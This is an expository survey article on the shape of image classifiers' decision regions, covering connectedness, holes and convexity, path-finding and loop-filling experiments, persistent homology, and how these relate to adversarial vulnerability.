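# The shape of classifier decision regions, and whether limited expressivity forces adversarial vulnerability

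## Decision regions and the questions asked about their shape

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which receive a photograph as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Every possible input is therefore a point in a space of d dimensions. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a point in 784 dimensions. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) uses photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, and each photograph is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

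The classifier assigns a label to every point in this space, including the vast majority that look like static to a person. This divides the space into decision regions, one per label. Researchers have studied whether each region is a single piece, whether it has holes, and how its boundary bends. They are interested partly because of a well-known weakness of neural networks: a change too small for a person to notice can move a photograph across a boundary and change its label.

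### From scores to regions

A classifier can be written as a function f that maps an input x to L scores, f₁(x) to f_L(x), one for each class. The label of x is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these raw scores are called logits. The softmax function usually converts them into probabilities, but it preserves their order, so the label doesn't change.

The decision region of a class (some papers write "classification region") is the set of all inputs the classifier gives that label. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, define it by strict inequalities, so x lies in the region of class i when its score f_i(x) is greater than every other class's score. Inputs where two classes tie for the highest score then belong to no region and make up the decision boundary between regions. The boundary between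 classes i and j is the set of points where F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) is zero and no third class scores higher. It usually has one dimension fewer than the input space, so for inputs in a plane it is a curve.

The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest point of the boundary. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) uses r(x) for the shortest perturbation that changes the label of x. The length of r(x) is the margin, and r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle. For example, a classifier of points in the plane with the scores f₁(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and f₂(x) = 10 has the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 as its boundary. The origin lies in the region of class 2, the nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.6), and the margin is 2. A simple formula gives the margin for any straight boundary, but not for the boundary of a deep network.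 Researchers therefore estimate r(x) with search algorithms such as DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and steps towards it.

An adversarial example starts from a natural input, meaning an unmodified example from the data, which the classifier labels correctly. A small change then alters the classifier's label but not the true class. The true class must stay the same because a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a classifier that then outputs "dog" is correct. As Fawzi and colleagues note, the literature often calls r(x) an adversarial perturbation. This looser usage makes little difference for image networks, because r(x) is typically far too small to change what the picture shows.

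### One piece, no holes, no dents

A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside it. Mathematicians call this property path-connectedness and distinguish it from a slightly weaker one. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) defines both. The two properties coincide for open sets in d-dimensional space, and the decision regions discussed here are open because a neural network's scores vary continuously with the input and the inequalities are strict. A region that is not connected consists of several connected pieces, called its components.

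A connected region is simply connected if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, any path in the region can be continuously deformed into any other path with the same end points, keeping those points fixed and staying inside the region. Swaminathan and Akgün use a third description, in which every closed loop can be filled with a (possibly bent) disc that lies wholly in the region.

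A convex region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) writes this as the condition that if x and y are in the region, so is tx + (1 − t)y for every t from 0 to 1.

Four flat shapes show how these properties differ. A filled disc is connected, simply connected and convex. A thick letter U is connected, since a path can run down one arm, along the base and up the other, and it is simply connected, since any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the shape. It is not convex, because the straight segment between the tips of the arms crosses the empty space between them. A flat ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without crossing the hole. The ring is not convex either, since a segment between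 opposite points passes through the hole. Two separate discs, taken together as one region, are not connected, and so they are neither simply connected nor convex, although each disc alone has all three properties.

Every convex region is simply connected, and every simply connected region is connected. The U and the ring show that neither implication runs backwards.

In more than two dimensions, a tunnel through a region stops it from being simply connected, but an enclosed cavity does not. A hollow rubber ball is simply connected because any loop drawn on it can slide round to one side and contract to a point, whereas a loop around the hole of a doughnut cannot. Even in a space of 150,528 dimensions, a loop can be impossible to contract, as a simple counterexample from Swaminathan and Akgün shows. If a flat piece with two dimensions fewer than the whole is removed from the space (a point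 from the plane, a line from ordinary space), what remains is connected, but a loop around the missing piece cannot contract, however large d is.

A convex region is always connected, meaning in one piece, but a region that is not convex can be in one piece, like the letter U, or in several. Descriptions of decision regions often confuse the two properties and treat a region that is not convex as if it must be in several pieces. Fawzi and colleagues report that the regions of the image networks they tested appear to be connected and are "not convex bodies", and these findings are compatible.

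A network's construction does not by itself determine whether its decision regions are convex or connected. Tětková and colleagues describe how networks with the common ReLU activation (explained below) divide the input space into convex cells with flat faces and compute a linear function on each. Within one cell, the inputs of a given class form a convex set. The full decision region is the union of these sets, which can be non-convex or even disconnected.

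None of these properties determines the margin. Half of a plane is a very simple region, but a natural input can still lie very close to its straight edge. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that, for image classifiers, vulnerability to small perturbations near an image does not imply that the region around it is broken up. Conversely, a region could consist of many separate pieces and still be quite safe if every natural input lay deep inside its piece.

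Whether a region is connected can also depend on which inputs count as part of the space. The mathematical definitions usually cover all of d-dimensional space, but real pixel values lie between a minimum and a maximum, so possible images fill only a box. Beise and colleagues therefore also define a decision region within a bounded set. If the base of the U falls outside the box, only the two arms remain, and a region that is connected in the whole space is disconnected among possible images.

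### Expressivity, and a task whose answer has two pieces

A standard feedforward neural network computes its scores in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, called the activation function. The last layer usually omits the activation and produces the scores directly. Activation functions allow decision regions to take shapes that a linear classifier can't produce. Without them, the network would reduce to a linear classifier, whose regions are always convex because each is an intersection of half-spaces.

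The best-known activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by σ(t) = max{t, 0}, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative numbers by a small factor α between 0 and 1, so that σ(t) = max{t, αt}. This difference determines which proofs work. Leaky ReLU always increases and takes every real value, so its input can be recovered from its output, which is impossible for ReLU when the input is negative because all negative numbers become zero.

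The width of a layer is its number of units, and the depth of a network is its number of layers. Expressivity is the range of functions, and so of decision regions, that an architecture can produce with some choice of weights. It does not depend on training, so a network may be able to form a shape that training never produces. The classical result about expressivity, the universal approximation theorem, is that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired. Beise and colleagues point out that the theorem does not bound the width required, which limits its practical use.

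A small example shows the effect of width. Suppose the input is a single number, such as a temperature reading on a suitable scale. Class B, "normal", covers readings between −1 and 1. Class A, "out of range", covers those from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, so A lies on both sides of B. Half of all readings come from each class, spread evenly over its range.

The Bayes-optimal classifier for a task assigns each input the class that is most probable there, given the true distribution of inputs and labels. No other classifier has a lower error. It still makes mistakes where classes overlap, but in this example they do not overlap, so its error is zero. It outputs A when the reading is above 1 or below −1, and B in between, so its region for A is in two separate pieces.

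On a line, a connected region is an interval. The best that a classifier with only connected regions can do is give up one half of class A, for an error of 25 per cent. A network with one unit in its hidden layer can form only connected regions. With ReLU or leaky ReLU, the unit's output is monotonic, meaning that as the input grows it can rise or fall (or stay level), but not both rise and fall. The difference between the two scores is also monotonic, so it changes sign at most once. More layers of one unit each do not help, because a composition of monotonic functions is monotonic.

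A second hidden unit removes the obstacle. With ReLU, max{x, 0} + max{−x, 0} equals the absolute value of x. If this sum is the score of A and the constant 1 is the score of B, the network outputs A exactly when the reading is above 1 or below −1. With d = 1 input, the smallest sufficient width is therefore 2. Nguyen and colleagues prove a much more general limit of this kind, for networks of any depth with no layer wider than the input, under conditions on the weights and the activation function.

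The consequences of such a limit are less clear with more than one input dimension. Nguyen and colleagues place essentially the same task in the plane, where the data fill a horizontal strip with A at both ends and B in the middle. A connected region for A can now leave the strip at one end, pass above B through a part of the plane that contains no data, and return at the other end, forming an upside-down U. A classifier with this region makes no errors on the data. How much the detour matters depends largely on what kind of inputs it passes through.

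### The two questions

The question of what shapes trained networks produce goes back to Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017). In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, they asked whether deep networks create one large connected region per label or split each class into many small pieces, and they looked for an answer by constructing paths between images with the same label. The question is about particular networks after training, and the evidence on it comes from experiments.

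Nguyen and colleagues raised the other question in 2018, when they argued that a network too narrow to produce disconnected regions must join pieces that the Bayes-optimal classifier keeps apart, and that the path joining them makes adversarial examples possible. Their argument rests on what an architecture cannot do with any choice of weights, and it runs against the natural expectation that a simple, low-capacity classifier would be safer. They therefore recommended that at least one layer, preferably the first hidden one, have more units than the input has dimensions.

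Answering one question does not answer the other. If experiments find that every class has a connected region, the networks may have been too narrow to form disconnected regions, or they may have been wide enough but learned connected ones anyway. Only in the first case could limited expressivity explain their adversarial examples.

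## Evidence that each class occupies one connected region

Experimenters cannot check every pair of points in a decision region, so they test whether it is connected by taking some pairs of inputs with the same label and trying to build a path between each pair along which the label never changes. Each path they find shows that its two endpoints are in the same connected component.

### A path-finding algorithm

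The simplest candidate path between two images is a straight segment. Its points are blends of the two images, and the network does not always give them the same label as the endpoints. Fawzi and colleagues show two photographs with the same label whose connecting segment passes through the regions of four other classes. Their algorithm, first published in 2017, bends the segment where it leaves the region. Given inputs x₁ and x₂ with label y, it works as follows.

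1. Take the midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. If the network gives m a label other than y, find the smallest perturbation r for which m + r has the label y, and replace m with m + r.
3. Check the labels at closely spaced points on the two segments from x₁ to m and from m to x₂. If all of them are y, these segments form the path.
4. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on the pair x₁ and m and on the pair m and x₂, and join the two resulting paths.

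The final path is a chain of straight segments that meet at its anchor points. In step 3, the checks are spaced about one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original images.

Fawzi and colleagues ran the algorithm on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs in each of three scenarios. In the first, both end points were photographs from the validation set (images held back from training). In the second, one end point was an adversarial image, a photograph with a different label that had been perturbed slightly so that the network labelled it y. In the third, one end point was random noise perturbed in the same way. The network therefore gave both end points the same label in every scenario, but in the second and third they did not look like members of the same class.

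The algorithm found a path in every case. Fawzi and colleagues concluded in their 2017 preprint that a continuous path "always exists" between such points, but in the 2018 version they wrote only that the evidence "hints" at this. They obtained similar results on three deeper networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, but gave figures only for CaffeNet.

The paths had about 10 anchor points on average and were almost straight. Fawzi and colleagues measured straightness by dividing the length of a path by the distance between its end points, and the average ratio was about 1.0001. A path of length L whose end points are a distance D apart lies within an ellipsoid of half-width ½√(L² − D²). For L = 1.0001 D, the half-width is about 0.007 D, so the path is never more than about 0.7 per cent of D from the straight line between its end points.

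### What a successful search establishes

The algorithm checks labels only at sampled points, so a path could leave the region and return between two checks. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal certificate that the whole path stays inside, but they consider their sampling conservative, especially for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to limit how sharply the boundary bends.

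The choice of pairs matters more. If the algorithm failed on one pair in 300, it would have only about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding on all 1,000, so failures must be rare among pairs chosen in this way. However, 1,000 pairs is only about one per ImageNet class in each scenario. A class could also have small isolated pockets that contain no validation photographs and that no perturbation search reaches. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the inputs people care about lie in one component per class more strongly than the claim that each region has no other components.

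A failed search would have been little evidence that a region is disconnected, because the algorithm can fail on a connected one. Consider the letter U from the previous section, with long arms and a narrow gap, and two points near the tips of its arms. Their midpoint lies in the gap, and the algorithm moves it to the nearest part of the letter, which is on one of the arms. One of the two new pairs again has a point on each arm, so the same step repeats. The algorithm never reaches the base, which is always farther away than the arms, and so it never finishes.

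In 2026, Swaminathan and Akgün used the same construction on six ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. To test whether closed loops could be filled, they built each loop from four paths between images with the same label. They completed all 1,000 loops for each network, or 24,000 paths in total, though 61 loops required a substitute image or a repeated run after an invalid image or a missing output. Their work extends the finding of connection to newer architectures, but they did not report the paths' lengths or anchor points, so it does not show whether the paths are equally straight.

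### Paths on which the network stays confident

A path can keep its label even if the network is barely more confident in that label than in the next one. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the class in question. The loss is 0 when the network is certain of the class and about 0.001 when the probability is 99.9 per cent. They call an input with a loss near zero a mode, a term from research on network weights, where earlier studies had found paths of low loss between separately trained versions of a network.

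They started from two ImageNet photographs, A and C, to which GoogLeNet gives the same label with a loss of around 0.0001 or less. They computed the loss at 1,000 points along the segment between them and found the point B where it was highest. They then adjusted B by gradient descent until its loss was low, moving it only at right angles to the line from A to C and penalising large changes. The adjusted image, B′, looks almost the same as B; the largest pixel difference is 1 to 5 per cent of the image's maximum pixel value. The loss stayed below 0.001 along the path from A to B′ to C. Where a new barrier exceeded this threshold, they repeated the procedure on that segment.

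Vrabel and colleagues report that they could always find a low-loss path in the examples they tested. Their large samples instead measure the highest loss on the straight segment before any repair. For 5,000 pairs of photographs, the median was 1.79, or a probability of about 17 per cent for the class. For 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial image, it was 5.99, or about 0.25 per cent. These samples leave out some of the less well-matched pairs, because the researchers drew seven pairs per class and discarded the two whose end points differed most in loss.

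The straight line to an adversarial image usually crosses a much higher barrier. In the case described in detail, A was a photograph of a golf ball and the other end point was a picture of a revolver, altered so that the network labelled it "golf ball". Adding one corner to the path left substantial barriers on both halves, but further rounds removed them. This agrees with the second scenario of Fawzi and colleagues, in which every adversarial image was in the same component as a photograph with the same label, so the network's mistakes do not appear to create separate regions.

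The difference in barriers is large enough to help detect adversarial images. Vrabel and colleagues trained a detector on the logits and the loss along the line from an input to a reference image of the predicted class. They compared it with five earlier detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in 10 classes. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong attack based on optimisation, its accuracy was 93.7 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best earlier detector. It also did better than the earlier detectors against DeepFool, but on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, one of them beat it on that attack. Against the simplest attack, a single step along the gradient, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 69.8 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent for the best alternative. Vrabel and colleagues' explanation is that the simpler attacks only push an image away from its correct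 class, whereas the stronger ones also steer it towards a particular wrong class, which produces a clearer barrier.

### Easy repairs and nearly straight paths

Step 2 of the path-finding algorithm is a targeted adversarial attack on the midpoint, which is a blended image. It looks for the smallest change that gives the midpoint a chosen label. If a network is vulnerable to such attacks, the change is tiny, so the new anchor point lies almost on the straight line and the path is nearly straight. The ratio of 1.0001 may therefore reflect how easy CaffeNet is to attack as much as any simplicity in the shape of its regions. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Fawzi and colleagues did not present their result this way.

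Two later observations fit the inference. Vrabel and colleagues remark that their search for B′ resembles using gradient descent to find adversarial examples. Swaminathan and Akgün used a similar repair to move points with the wrong label back into the region, and measured the displacements in three of their filled loops. The largest was about a twentieth of one of the 256 levels each colour value can take (root mean square over the image, in their weighted measure). They caution that the repairs in their other loops could be larger.

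The algorithm's success on real networks remains evidence that each class occupies a connected region, because adversarial vulnerability can explain why the paths are straight but not why they exist. Imagine a floor of small hexagonal tiles in three colours, laid so that no two tiles of the same colour touch. Every point is close to a tile of every colour, so each repair would be tiny. But no path between two tiles of the same colour could stay on that colour, so the algorithm would keep subdividing without success.

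If the inference is right, paths should bend more in networks that resist small perturbations. The usual way to get such a network is adversarial training, or training on adversarially perturbed inputs with their correct labels. To test the inference directly, one could run the same path-finder on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one and compare the length ratios. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) makes a related comparison, using a different algorithm to move through a region.

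### Walking from a goose to a terrier

Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image of another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network confident that it sees a goose. A level set is a set of inputs to which the network gives the same confidence. At the current image x, the algorithm computes the difference Δ between the target and x, and the gradient g, which is the direction in which the loss for "goose" rises fastest. It then removes from Δ the part that lies along g, which leaves

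Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g.

A small step in this direction brings the image closer to the terrier and barely changes the confidence. The confidence may drop slightly because the boundary of the level set is curved, so the algorithm also takes a small, bounded step against g to restore it. The walk ends if the confidence falls too far below that of the source image. The walk can go far because each step has to avoid only one of the d directions.

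With an ordinary ResNet-50, the walk ended at an image that looks like the terrier, but the network still labelled it "goose" with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the procedure for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each, on normally and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The table gives their averages. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between the final image and the target, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the last three columns give the network's confidence in the source class.

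| Network | Distance from target | Confidence at source | Confidence on straight line to final image | Confidence in triangle of source and two final images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

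Adversarial training raises the final distance from about 2 grey levels out of 255 to about 7 for ResNet-50, and from about 3 to about 12 for DeiT-S. The source region therefore stays roughly four times as far from photographs of other classes in the adversarially trained networks, a change in the direction expected from the inference. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 4 grey levels per pixel, so the typical distance moved from inside this range to outside it.

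This support is indirect because Balasubramanian and colleagues measured how close a region comes to natural photographs of other classes, whereas the path-finder has to repair blends of two images. They also used the same algorithm settings for all four networks, so a search tuned to each one might come closer. Adversarial training did not remove the phenomenon. The final images for the adversarially trained DeiT-S contain visible traces of the source but still look much more like the target.

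The walk may be crooked, but confidence also stays high along the straight line from the source to the final image, as the fourth column shows. The source region therefore has a long limb that ends close to the target photograph. Since this happened for arbitrary targets, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that there may be as many such limbs as there are images in all the other classes. If the region has this shape, the repairs in step 2 would be small, because part of the region would lie close to almost any midpoint.

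They also tested ordinary targeted adversarial examples on a normal ResNet-50. Each of 1,000 pairs consisted of a photograph of the target class and an adversarial example with the same label. Along the straight line between the two, the model's median confidence in the target class was high at both ends and close to zero in between. They say this shows the "disconnected nature" of standard attacks, but it shows only that the straight line leaves the region of high confidence. The bent path between the golf ball and the altered revolver demonstrates that two inputs can be connected even when confidence drops along the straight line between them.

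### Whether high dimension alone could connect a region

A class's region may be connected even without training. Vrabel and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with random weights. Such a network recognises no photographs, so they used optimisation to generate two inputs, both with a loss below 0.0005 for the same class. After two rounds of repair, the loss stayed below 0.001 along a path of four straight segments between them. They conjecture that connection is a general effect of high dimension, and they explain it using percolation theory, which was developed to describe porous materials.

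The argument begins by dividing the input space into cubes so small that the network's output hardly changes within any one of them. Each cube then gets a label according to the range in which its output falls. Two neighbouring cubes with the same label form a passage, so the question becomes whether a chain of such cubes joins two given ones. Suppose each cube has a given label with probability p, independently of the others, and let P be the probability that a cube with this label belongs to the one very large cluster. A cube is outside the cluster only if none of its neighbours both has the same label and belongs to the cluster. If there are about d neighbours, this gives

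1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≈ e^(−pdP).

When pd is large, P is close to 1, and the share of cubes outside the large cluster is roughly e^(−pd). With 1,000 equally likely labels and d = 150,528, pd is about 150, so practically every cube belongs to its label's large cluster. On a two-dimensional square grid, by contrast, a label needs a probability of about 0.59 to form an unbounded cluster, so at most one label could do so.

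Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the assumption of independence. They present a conjecture with a proof sketch, not a theorem, because nearby inputs produce similar outputs even in an untrained network. They expect this correlation to make connection more likely, but it can also have the opposite effect. High dimension helps only if the label depends on many directions at once. If the "out of range" classifier from the previous section takes d-dimensional inputs but its label depends on only one coordinate, its region for class A is two half-spaces separated by a slab, and they stay disconnected however large d becomes.

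The sketch also covers only untrained networks, which may barely distinguish between inputs. Swaminathan and Akgün, for example, found that a randomly initialised network gave all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images the same label. When Vrabel and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 through training, the average barrier between optimised inputs fell early and then levelled off, while its variation grew. They speculate, but have not tested, that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs, which would explain the low barriers on straight lines in trained networks.

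If the percolation account is broadly right, connected regions would be common even in networks wide enough to form disconnected ones.

### Fragments on two-dimensional slices

Pictures of decision regions can suggest that a class occupies several separate regions. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took the plane through three CIFAR-10 images and coloured each point by the label the network gave it. They chose such planes because the labels change little elsewhere. On planes through images with shuffled pixels, the regions were large and smooth, and they proved that a network whose output varies smoothly enough must give almost the same output over most of the input space.

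On planes through real images, the regions were sometimes in many pieces, especially in networks that could only just fit their training data. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths (k = 64 is the standard width) after replacing 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. At k = 10, the regions on these planes broke into many small pieces. This is around the width at which the network begins to fit all the training labels and its test error peaks. Much narrower and much wider networks had smooth regions. The fragments appeared even on planes through three correctly labelled images of the same class.

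In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) confirmed the pattern on another convolutional architecture with 10 per cent of the labels altered. They took 500 planes, each through three training images of the same class, evaluated 2,500 points per plane, and counted the connected groups of points with the same label. The average count was very low before training. As the width increased, it rose and fell with the test error. They also compared measures for predicting the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data. On the benchmark's test tasks, the number of pieces scored 17.0, while the share of the plane covered by other classes scored 25.9 (higher is better). The area covered by other classes thus seems to be more informative than the number of pieces.

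These counts don't contradict the path experiments, because a slice through a connected region can be in several pieces. Cutting a doughnut in half across the ring exposes two separate discs on each half, even though the rest of the ring connects them. A plane through CIFAR-10 images spans only 2 of the 3,072 dimensions, so a path can leave it in 3,070 independent directions. A slice in one piece also doesn't prove that the region is connected, since other components may lie outside the plane.

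Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this in an actual network. In a two-dimensional slice, the straight line between the two photographs crosses four foreign regions, but their algorithm joined the same photographs by a path that leaves the slice at its anchor points. Sampling can also miss a connection within a slice. If the 2,500 points form a square grid, there are only 50 along each side, so a narrow bridge between two pieces can fall between the points. By comparison, the path-finder checked about 10,000 points along a single line.

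The two lines of work leave one case open. A network that has fitted a cat photograph with the training label "frog" must have some "frog" region around that photograph, which could be separate from the rest of the class or connected to it. The path experiments suggest that it is connected, because their adversarial end points also had labels that did not match their appearance and were still connected to the rest of their class. But Fawzi and colleagues tested standard ImageNet networks, not networks fitted to randomised labels at the width where slices fragment most. Running the path-finder from the small pieces in those slices to ordinary images with the same label would settle many of these cases if the searches succeeded.

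## Holes and non-convexity in a connected region

A path-finding search cannot reveal a hole. It would find a path between every pair of points in a flat ring, which is connected but not simply connected. To look for holes, an experimenter has to try to fill closed loops with discs that stay inside the region.

Swaminathan and Akgün did this in 2026, in what they believe is the first such study of deep image classifiers. Their surfaces are two-dimensional whatever the dimension of the input space, because a connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can be filled by a disc that stays inside the region.

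### Filling a loop

The procedure starts from four images to which the network gives the same label. The path-finding algorithm joins them in a cycle, and the resulting loop stays fixed from then on. The first candidate surface is a single patch with the four images as its corners, z₀₀, z₁₀, z₀₁ and z₁₁. Its points are the blends

Q(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v) z₀₀ + u(1 − v) z₁₀ + (1 − u)v z₀₁ + uv z₁₁,

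where u and v run from 0 to 1. The size of a patch is the largest distance between two of its corners, and a threshold τ separates small patches from large ones. The procedure then treats each patch as follows.

1. If the patch is no larger than τ and its corners all have the right label, accept it.
2. If the patch is larger than τ, check the labels on a grid of points across it, and accept it if they are all right.
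3. Otherwise, cut the patch into four. The new corners start as averages of the old ones, except that those on the edge of the surface lie on the fixed loop.
4. Move each new interior corner that has the wrong label back into the region with a small targeted perturbation, and repeat the procedure on the four smaller patches.

In the main experiments, τ was half a grey level (out of 255), measured as a root mean square over the image. Swaminathan and Akgün allow 14 rounds of subdivision and count the loop as unresolved if any patch reaches this limit without passing either check.

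They tried one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in each of six networks and filled all 6,000. None of the surfaces needed more than 10 rounds of subdivision. The average number of patches ranged from about 4,500 for Swin-T to about 24,000 for DenseNet-121, but these figures depend heavily on the choice of loop. For about one class in five, taking the same four images in a different order changed whether the first patch passed without subdivision.

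For each class, Swaminathan and Akgün made a loop from the first four images to which the network gave that label, so the loops were not random draws. If they had been, 6,000 successes without a failure would put the share of unfillable loops below about 1 in 2,000, with 95 per cent confidence. One loop per class is also weak evidence about any particular class, because a hole obstructs only the loops that go round it.

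They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. They trained a small convolutional network from two different sets of random starting weights, to an accuracy of about 68 per cent, and filled all 2,000 loops they tried. An untrained network gives nearly every image the same label, so they spread out the labels of two untrained networks by subtracting from each logit its average over the test images. In these adjusted networks they filled only 877 of 1,520 loops (58 per cent). The first patch was also much further from a valid surface. Typically 7 per cent of its sampled points had the right label, compared with about 82 per cent in the trained networks.

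The other 643 loops reached the subdivision limit, which does not prove that they have no filling. Even so, the gap is a weak reason to doubt that high dimension alone makes regions simple, which the percolation argument of Vrabel and colleagues might suggest. The reason is weak because the adjustment creates regions that the untrained networks did not have.

### A region with a known hole

To check that their procedure does not return a surface for every loop, Swaminathan and Akgün ran it on an artificial region with a hole of known size. Two of the region's 3,072 coordinates had to lie in a flat ring, and the rest were free. A loop that did not go around the hole passed at once, with a single patch. A loop around a hole with a radius of 12 grey levels ended unresolved, with 14,732 patches at the subdivision limit. The software still returned a mesh and marked the run as successful, so Swaminathan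 and Akgün accept a surface only if no patch ended at the limit.

Swaminathan and Akgün then shrank the hole. The procedure left the loop unresolved at radii of 4, 1 and 0.5 grey levels, but at 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 it accepted a filling that does not exist. However fine the mesh, at least one patch must go round the centre of the hole, with all its corners outside the hole. Two of those corners must then be at least √3 times the radius apart. For a radius of 0.5 this distance is 0.87, so the patch can never meet the threshold of 0.5. For a radius of 0.25 it is 0.43, so the patch can pass with the hole inside it. They caution that the cut-off they observed is specific to this region and loop.

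This limitation matters because the measured repairs to the real surfaces were at most a twentieth of a grey level. The areas with other labels that the repairs bypassed may be just as thin, and the test would miss holes that narrow. In additional runs with τ at an eighth of a grey level, the procedure filled 118 of 121 loops, and a repair failed in each of the other three. By the same geometry, even these runs could miss holes with a radius below about 0.07 grey levels.

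Labels can also change between the checked points. Swaminathan and Akgün resampled two of the Swin-T surfaces more densely and found the right label at 8,444 of 8,450 points. The six exceptions were all inside patches that the procedure had accepted because they were small, after checking only their corners. A certificate would require proof that the label holds everywhere between the samples and that neighbouring patches meet without gaps. Swaminathan and Akgün do not claim to have a certificate, and describe their results as consistent with simply connected regions at the tested resolution.

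### Counting holes from a sample of points

Persistent homology estimates the number of pieces and holes in a shape from a sample of its points, without constructing any paths or surfaces. These counts are called Betti numbers, where β₀ is the number of connected pieces, β₁ is the number of independent loops that no surface within the shape fills, and β₂ is the number of enclosed cavities. The surface of an inner tube has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 2 (one loop runs the long way round and the other runs round the cross-section) and β₂ = 1.

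The usual method joins every pair of sample points closer than a distance ε, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and does the same with tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents. When ε is zero, each point is a separate piece. As ε grows, pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Features that last over a wide range of ε probably belong to the underlying shape, while those that vanish quickly are probably noise.

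Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, adapted this method to the boundary between two classes. They join nearby points of opposite classes, then join any two points of the same class that share a neighbour in the other class, so the resulting shape follows the boundary. A version that adjusts the scale to the local density of points recovered all 25 rings in the boundary of an artificial data set, although the rings differed greatly in size.

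They then used the method to choose between trained networks. For each of MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, they trained 45 networks, one for every pair of classes. They scored the complexity of each network and each data set by adding up its Betti numbers over all scales. On average, a network classified a new data set more accurately if their complexities were close. For example, the data set of 0s and 4s has a complexity of 479. A network trained on 0 and 9, with a complexity of 525, classified it with 96.1 per cent accuracy, while one trained on 0 and 5, with a complexity of 1,058, was 63.4 per cent accurate. A handwritten 9 also looks more like a 4 than a 5 does, which could explain this example without any topology.

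Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right counts with high probability, but only if the samples near the boundary are dense compared with the width of the widest tube that fits around the boundary without running into itself. The number of samples needed grows with the number of small balls it takes to cover the boundary, which generally grows exponentially with dimension. The boundary of an MNIST classifier has 783 dimensions, and the experiments used about 1,000 test images per class. With so few samples, the scores probably reflect how the two classes' images are arranged more than the boundary between them. In the published MNIST results, the loop counts calculated from a network's labels are identical to those from the true labels for every pair of digits.

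The number of holes in a decision boundary can also differ from the number in the region it bounds. A filled disc has no holes, but its boundary is a circle, which has one (β₁ = 1). The results of Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore neither support nor contradict the loop-filling experiments. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (2020) addresses the same problem using active learning, in which the algorithm selects the points to be labelled. This uses labels more efficiently, but the method still estimates the homology of the boundary.

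### Mixtures of images with the same label

Convexity is easier to disprove than the absence of holes, since a single blend of two inputs that leaves the region is enough.

Fawzi and colleagues took k validation images with the same label and mixed them using random non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the region for that label were convex, every mixture would keep the label. In the three ImageNet networks they tested (a ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-19), a random mixture of two images kept the label about 80 per cent of the time, and the rate fell much lower as k increased towards 8.

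The results for two images are enough to determine whether the regions are convex. If every blend of two points in a region stayed inside it, every blend of three would too, because a blend of three points is a blend of one of them with a blend of the other two. The results for larger values of k show where the region has gaps. Mixtures of many images lie in the middle of the set that the images span, and the network gives them the common label less often than it does blends of two. A plausible reason is that averaging many photographs produces a grey blur that looks like none of them.

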